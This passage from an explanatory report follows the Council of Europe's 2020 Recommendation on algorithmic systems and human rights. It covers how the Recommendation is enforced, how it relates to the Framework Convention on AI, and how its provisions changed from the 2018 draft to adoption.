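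The city's supplier can keep less secret than the bank, because B 5.3 makes no exception for trade secrets in assessments conducted by or for states. Suppliers can reasonably argue for keeping a fraud model's source code private, since publishing it would help competitors copy the model and fraudsters evade it. But the cleaner needs only the reasons for one decision, not the source code.

The appendix is useful only if supervisors have the time and expertise to check it. Sometimes only the company's own engineers know that something is missing. B 6.2 therefore calls for protecting employees who warn regulators or the public about human rights failures in the systems they build.

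### Enforcement through national law and reporting

Nobody can sue on the Recommendation alone. If the city refused the cleaner a non-automated decision, her lawyer would have to rely on national law, such as a duty to give reasons or a ban on discrimination. The lawyer could cite B 4.3 as a guide to interpreting that law, but the judge would not have to follow the guideline.

After using the remedies available in her own country, she could apply to the European Court of Human Rights. She would have to prove a violation of the Convention itself, and the Recommendation could at most help the Court decide what the Convention requires. The seller would have to bring his case against the state for failing to protect him from the marketplace.

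The other route is political. In request 9, the ministers ask governments to review "regularly" the measures they have taken and to report on them at home and within the Committee of Ministers. The ministers set no deadline, format or indicators, and assign no independent body to check the reports. A government could describe a few conferences and training courses and say nothing about people like the cleaner. A useful report would include how many authorities tell people about their algorithms, how many decisions people challenge and how often they win. States that followed B 4.4 would already have some of these figures.

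### CAHAI and the Framework Convention on AI

The Council of Europe began to consider binding rules before it adopted the guidelines. In September 2019, the month MSI-AUT agreed its final draft, the Committee of Ministers adopted terms of reference for the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which was to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain.

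CAHAI adopted its feasibility study in December 2020. According to a primer on the study, *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), CAHAI proposed nine principles and priorities and concluded that existing rules were inadequate. The Recommendation had been adopted eight months earlier, so CAHAI apparently did not think it was enough.

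Another committee replaced CAHAI in 2022 and negotiated the treaty, according to the Council of Europe's summary of the process. The Recommendation's influence is easier to document at this later stage. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) lists it among the texts the negotiators took into account, alongside the EU AI Act and AI principles from the OECD and UNESCO. The list does not show which ideas came from which text. Like B 4.3, the treaty links information to the ability to contest a decision, but the negotiators could also have taken that idea from data protection law.

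The Council of Europe (2024) opened the Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Convention would make some of the Recommendation's protections binding, usually in a weaker form.

| Matter | Recommendation | Framework Convention on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | People can identify an algorithm's role at first contact, even if it only aids a decision (B 4.2) | States "seek to ensure" that people know when they are interacting with an AI system (Article 15) |
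| Information | Explanation of the system's process, reasoning and possible outcome (B 4.3) | Enough documented information to contest decisions that the system made or "substantially informed" (Article 14) |
| Challenge | Hearing, thorough review and possible non-automated decision (B 4.3) | Complaint to an authority, and effective procedural safeguards where the impact is significant (Articles 14 and 15) |
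| Follow-up | Regular reports, with no deadline (request 9) | First report within two years, and independent national oversight (Articles 24 and 26) |

The treaty's notice rule would probably not help the cleaner, because she never interacts with the scoring system. Article 14 would be more useful to her, since the city would have to document the system and she could complain to an authority. She would have no express right to a non-automated decision. In the Explanatory Report, the Council of Europe gives human review before or after a decision as an example of a suitable safeguard, but leaves each state to judge which systems have a "significant" impact. It also expects states to balance transparency against trade secrets, which is a weaker requirement than the one in B 4.1.

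The treaty is narrower in other ways. It does not apply to national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. Like the EU AI Act, it leaves out simple rule-based software.

States must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, including the city's supplier. For other companies, such as the online marketplace, Article 3 lets each state either apply the treaty's main obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to the Explanatory Report, those measures can be voluntary. In a state that relied on voluntary measures, the furniture seller might be no better off than under Chapter C.

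In the law article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova argues that the treaty's treatment of public and private uses reflects the setting in which states negotiated it. The negotiators included the United States, Japan and other non-European states as well as the Council of Europe's members. In their declarations so far, governments have chosen different ways to apply the treaty to companies. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page records that Norway will apply the obligations to companies directly and that the EU will do so through the AI Act, while Ukraine chose other appropriate measures.

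The treaty is not in force as of December 2026. Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026), but in late October the Dutch database showed only one ratification, by the EU. Five signatories must ratify, including at least three Council of Europe member states, which the EU is not, and a waiting period of at least three months then follows. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

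### Binding duties or broad guidelines

Critics of this arrangement want firmer law. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported complaints that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms and creates loopholes. The complaint about enforcement is largely fair at the international level, because the treaty creates no court and states settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, but it is less fair at the national level, where Article 26 requires independent oversight bodies with adequate powers. Both complaints apply more strongly to the Recommendation, which has no mandatory oversight.

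The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has also called for stronger regulation to protect women and girls from gender bias and online violence. It warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". This supports the case for binding duties on companies, because the seller can hardly challenge a discriminatory filter if the company is free to decide how much to tell him.

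The arguments for non-binding guidelines are speed and breadth. MSI-AUT began work in January 2018, and the guidelines applied to all 47 member states 27 months later. The treaty process began in September 2019 and has not yet produced a treaty in force. The guidelines also cover simple rule-based software and address companies of every size, rather than leaving each government to decide whether to include companies.

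The treaty negotiations suggest that this breadth depended partly on the lack of legal force. Once the text was to be binding, governments insisted on choosing how to cover private companies. They might well have refused to sign a binding version of Chapter C in 2020. But a parliament that wants to help the cleaner or the seller can write B 4.3 and C 4.4 into national law without waiting for other governments.

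## How the text changed between 2018 and 2020

Governments adopted the Recommendation 17 months after MSI-AUT produced its first full draft. In that time the experts dropped several rights they had proposed for individuals and wrote firmer rules on when to refuse a system. The wording changed again after the experts had finished, and one late change removed a rule against buying systems too secret to assess.

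### From the first version to adoption

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | The experts discuss a first version by an outside consultant |
| 12 November 2018 | Date of the 2018 draft |
| 18–19 March 2019 | The experts discuss a revision by the co-rapporteurs |
| 26 June 2019 | Date of the consultation draft |
| 5 July to 19 August 2019 | The public can comment |
| 23–24 September 2019 | The experts agree their final draft |
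| 5 November 2019 | The secretariat sends it to the CDMSI |
| 3–5 December 2019 | The CDMSI approves it with adjustments |
| 8 April 2020 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the Recommendation |

Julia Powles, a research fellow at New York University and Cornell Tech, wrote the first version because the appointed rapporteur had unexpectedly become unavailable. The experts discussed it at their second meeting, in mid-September. They wanted an "innovation-neutral" text that would help states reduce the risks of algorithms and increase the benefits. They also asked for a clearer preamble and new chapters on data analysis and modelling. They decided against detailed rules for particular sectors, but suggested using freedom of expression and the media as examples.

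The result was the Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018). It has the new chapters, and its preamble uses content moderation on online platforms as an example. A later paragraph singles out facial recognition as a privacy concern. Neither topic appears in the adopted text.

By March 2019 Pierluigi Perri and Joe McNamee had revised the draft. According to the Council of Europe's report of the third meeting, members asked for clear, succinct messages that left little room for misinterpretation. They wanted the text to cover automated processes other than machine learning, and to relate a system's impact to its context, purpose, functionality and scale. They also asked for a clearer distinction between what states should do about their own systems and what laws they should pass for everyone else. The 2018 draft had opened with "data analytics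 and machine learning". Following the members' request about scope, the adopted text also covers systems that follow fixed rules.

The Council of Europe's *Invitation to comment by 19 August 2019* (2019) opened the consultation draft to the public. According to the Council of Europe, over 50 sets of comments arrived, more than twice the 23 that MSI-NET had received in 2017 on a draft recommendation of its own. Some of the comments conflicted. In September, Perri and McNamee explained how they had dealt with the comments, and the experts then settled the text. Members could still object in writing to "particularly debated paragraphs" until 29 September, but none did. The Council of Europe's report of the meeting does not identify those paragraphs.

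Many members stressed at this last meeting that governments should regularly review their measures and report on them. The 2018 draft required only the review. The experts' final draft, published as the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights*, also includes the duty to report, which is now in request 9.

The secretariat emailed this draft to the CDMSI's members and observers and asked for feedback by 24 November. One observer, a civil society coalition on internet rights, forwarded the email to its own mailing list and invited comments that it could pass on (IRPCoalition, *Draft recommendations AUT & JOQ*, 2019). The CDMSI then approved the text "with some minor adjustments", subject to legal and linguistic checks, according to the Council of Europe's *Report of the 17th meeting* (2019). The Council of Europe's *Abridged report of the 17th meeting of the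 Steering Committee* (2020), a summary for the ministers' deputies, refers to "few revisions", but neither document lists them.

### The right to obfuscation

Paragraph 1.4 of the 2018 draft included a "right to obfuscation". The experts defined obfuscation as deliberately adding ambiguous, confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. They called it a valid form of expression and wrote that humans have no obligation to make themselves "legible to automation". Under the draft, states were to ensure that all algorithmic systems gave people a way to exercise this right.

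Read literally, this was unworkable, because the city in the earlier example would have had to give benefit claimants a way to submit misleading information to its fraud-scoring system.

By the summer of 2019 the experts had added that the law could restrict people's efforts to make themselves "illegible". IFLA (2019), the international federation of library associations, responded to that version by asking that any restrictions be transparent, proportionate and subject to due legal process. The experts' final draft no longer used the word "obfuscation" and recognised such efforts as a form of "informational self-determination", meaning control over one's own data. It allowed only exceptions that were provided for by law and "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society".

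The word "obfuscation" came back before adoption. B 2.1 now covers efforts to be illegible "including through obfuscation", but it omits the word "proportionate". This omission probably makes little difference, because the preamble still requires all restrictions on human rights to be proportionate. The return of "obfuscation" matters more, because someone who feeds false clicks to a tracking program can point to the word and does not have to argue that false data make a person illegible.

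The adopted clause is still weaker than the 2018 version, because states should accept obfuscation as legitimate but need not ensure that systems accommodate it. Unlike the 2018 version, it covers people's physical environment, so it could protect someone who wears patterned clothing to confuse a camera.

### Experiments and public code

The 2018 draft also contained a "right to abstain from computational experimentation", whether by action or inaction. It applied to every experiment, so an online shop testing which of two button colours led to more sales would have had to let customers stay out of the test.

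The experts later replaced this right with the consent rule now in B 3.1. The new rule covers only experiments likely to have significant effects on human rights, so it does not cover the shop's test. It protects people better in the experiments it does cover, because they are left out unless they agree to take part. The ban on deceptive or exploitative experiments is also new.

Two provisions on software code disappeared. Under paragraph 1.2 of the 2018 draft, relevant technology developed with public funds should be open source, so that anyone can read and reuse the code. Under paragraph 4.1, states should follow the principle of "public money, public code" in public services. In both the final draft and the adopted text, B 4.1 instead calls for "appropriate levels of transparency".

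This was a loss for outside scrutiny. Under the 2018 wording, a journalist would have had a strong argument for seeing the code of the city's fraud system, at least if the city had paid to develop it. Under B 4.1, the city can reply that a description of the main criteria is enough. But B 4.1 also covers systems that companies use, and it limits trade secret and intellectual property claims. IFLA welcomed a version of this limit in its comments, so the experts must have written it by June 2019.

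### Companies' duties and the refusal of systems

Several duties of companies became looser after 2018:

- **Impact assessments.** States should have required private actors to assess systems that could "profoundly affect" human rights, both before and during deployment. B 5.1 does not mention companies or timing. The earlier wording would have settled whether a bank must assess its own loan software.
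- **Regulators.** Companies "should consult supervisory authorities" about such systems. Under C 5.1 they only "should have the possibility" to do so.
- **Arbitration.** The experts had named compulsory arbitration clauses as an example of terms that companies may not impose. C 4.4 keeps the general ban on obstacles to remedies but not the example.

All three changes were already in the experts' final draft, so government delegates did not introduce them when they reviewed it that December.

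The rules on refusing a system became firmer. In the 2018 preamble, the experts wrote only that risk management should include "the possibility of refusing deployment" when possible harms were too grave. They later added B 5.4, under which public authorities should not use a system with significant risks that cannot be mitigated. The 2018 draft also lacks the definition of high risk, the comparison with alternatives, collective redress and protection for whistle-blowers.

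### Changes after the experts had finished

The wording of many provisions changed between November 2019 and April 2020. Most of the changes are matters of style, but these affect the substance:

| Provision | Experts' final draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 10 | Many uses have little potential for harm and "do not trigger" obligations | Any potential adverse impact engages state obligations and company responsibilities |
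| Paragraph 15 | Risk management should require the refusal of certain systems | Member states should require it |
| B 3.6 | Comparison with other options also tests the decision to use or buy a system | Comparison tests the system, its performance and its output |
| B 4.2 | Algorithmic decisions should be identifiable | They should be identifiable and traceable |
| B 5.2 | No purchase if secrecy frustrates a meaningful impact assessment | Secrecy "should not inhibit" effective assessments |
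| B 5.3 | States should create tiered processes for independent oversight | States should identify or create them "where necessary" |

The change to B 5.2 matters most. Suppose the supplier of the fraud system refuses to tell the city which data the model uses. Under the experts' wording, the city should not buy the system. Under the adopted wording, the supplier's secrecy should not be an obstacle, but B 5.2 does not specify what the city should do if it is. Officials could therefore record that they had asked for the information and still sign the contract.

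Other provisions fill only part of the gap. B 5.4 bars a system if an assessment identifies serious risks, but an assessment without the necessary information may not find them. Paragraph 15 requires refusal when opacity makes human oversight impractical, which is harder to show than a supplier's refusal to answer questions. The adopted sentence has the advantage of also covering systems that an authority already uses or builds itself, whereas the experts' rule covered only purchases. But the experts' rule was much easier to enforce, because it gave the city a reason to refuse the purchase and the supplier a reason to cooperate.

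It is unclear who removed the rule. The CDMSI's delegates, the staff who carried out the legal and linguistic checks, and the ministers' deputies all could have done so. A ban on certain purchases is hard to describe as a minor adjustment, so either the delegates did not think it important or somebody removed it after their meeting. The reports of the meeting do not show which happened or give a reason for the change.

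Other late changes strengthened the text. Under the experts' version of paragraph 10, an authority could have decided that a system had minimal potential for harm and that the authority therefore had no human rights obligations to consider. The adopted paragraph no longer allows this. It also drops the experts' definition of a "significant human rights impact", although the term still appears in B 3.1 and elsewhere. The loss is small because the definition was circular. Under it, an impact was significant if it engaged obligations or responsibilities.

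The word "traceable" in B 4.2 could help people who challenge a decision months later. If the authority has replaced its software by then, those people need a record that the old version flagged them. But the ministers did not define the term or say how long authorities should keep such records.

The experts used "meaningful" or "meaningfully" 12 times in their final draft, and neither word appears in the adopted text. The adopted text has "effective" in three of those places, "full" in two, and no substitute in the other seven. Such consistent removal looks more like an editorial rule than a series of political objections. The legal and linguistic checks would have been a natural time to apply such a rule.

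The edits hardly changed the meaning in most places, but they may have weakened B 5.4. The experts' draft barred systems whose significant risks authorities could not "meaningfully" mitigate. The final text drops "meaningfully", so a city that assigned two caseworkers to check 58,500 flags could more easily claim that it had mitigated the risk. The next sentence of the Recommendation still calls for "adequate measures", but only for systems already in use. The edits improved B 4.3, where the experts' "actual review" of a contested decision became a "thorough review".

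### The Convention 108 committee

The best evidence of outside influence concerns the consultative committee for Convention 108. Its scientific expert, Alessandro Mantelero, attended all of MSI-AUT's meetings, and its members, president and secretariat commented during the summer consultation. On 21 November 2019 the committee commented again, this time on the experts' final draft. Its requests, in the opinion that the Council of Europe published, are specific enough to compare with the adopted text.

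| Committee's comment | Adopted text |
|---|---|
| Consultation by sector may be necessary (B 1.1) | Adds consultation "at sector level where appropriate" |
| Data may lose their context (B 2.2) | Adds "decontextualised use" |
| Consent rules should not seem limited to systems with significant impacts (C 2.1) | Deletes that limit |
| Data protection requires more than privacy settings (C 2.2) | Adds a reference to "all relevant data protection standards" |
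| A company's own staff can be a security risk (C 3.3) | Adds illegal access by staff |
| Consent is only one legal ground for using personal data (C 2.1) | No change |
| The law should already have settled whether a system's goal is legitimate (B 3.3) | Evaluation of the goal remains |
| The high-risk threshold is narrower than in data protection law (B 5.1) | Threshold remains |
| Alternatives to an algorithm may perform worse (B 5.2) | No change |

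Five changes that match the committee's comments, made in the right paragraphs within five months, are unlikely to be a coincidence, especially with a word as unusual as "decontextualised". They do not prove that the committee caused them, since a government delegation could have made the same requests. Each change involved only a few words. The committee's objections to the goal evaluation and the threshold would have changed the rules themselves, and they did not succeed.

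The experts' 2018 draft allowed companies to process personal data on the basis of consent "or on another legitimate basis laid down by law". The final draft omitted this alternative, which the committee's comment on consent would have restored. It may have disappeared when the co-rapporteurs reorganised the chapters on data protection principles and data quality, after members asked in March 2019 for a clearer separation between the two.

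Under B 5.2, states should keep alternatives to essential private services viable. The committee objected that if a hospital uses AI to recognise images, its older method might be less accurate. The objection is sensible, although a less accurate method would still be useful if the supplier withdrew the system.

### Civil society, companies and governments

Access Now, a digital rights group, submitted joint comments on the consultation draft with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In Access Now's *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019), the group lists four main requests, and all have counterparts in the experts' final draft:

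- Paragraph 4 names freedom of assembly among the rights at stake.
- B 5.1 makes impact assessments mandatory for high-risk systems. Access Now had asked for this for systems that public authorities deploy.
- B 6.2 calls for research that takes account of marginalised and vulnerable groups.
- C 1.4 asks companies to follow a standard due diligence framework against discrimination.

The matches suggest the comments had an effect, but Access Now had taken some of its language from recommendations by the Council of Europe's own Commissioner for Human Rights. The experts could have used the same source or acted on similar requests in the other submissions.

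The librarians' influence is easier to identify, because few others were likely to ask for the same things. IFLA wanted governments to consult libraries, and request 5 includes "public libraries" in its list of groups to consult. IFLA also asked that digital literacy programmes consider "culture" among the kinds of diversity, and the final draft refers to "cultural" background. Its larger proposals failed, including an observatory to study how algorithms affect intellectual freedom and public access to source data where privacy permits. IFLA also suggested that great uncertainty about a system's effects could be reason enough not to deploy it, but the adopted rules on refusal do not go that far.

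The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) attended MSI-AUT's meetings as an observer. ECNL (2020) reported that the Recommendation incorporated most of its suggestions, including parts of the provisions on testing, transparency and consultation by companies. This is ECNL's own account, and it doesn't compare its original proposals with the results. The 2018 draft already had a rule on consultation by companies, but it covered only complaint procedures. The final draft extends it to the design and use of algorithmic systems. ECNL also wanted B 1.1, on lawmaking, and B 5.2, on impact assessment, to mention civil society explicitly. Neither does, and the broader terms "stakeholders" and "affected parties" in B 1.1 leave governments more freedom to choose whom they consult.

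The influence of companies and individual governments is much harder to trace. The Council of Europe's report of the September 2019 meeting names only the European Commission and the Convention 108 committee among those who commented, and does not connect any comment to a change. Microsoft and Google had people at that meeting and at the one a year earlier, and could also have made suggestions at either. The looser duty to consult regulators suits technology companies, but the meeting reports contain no evidence that the companies asked for it.
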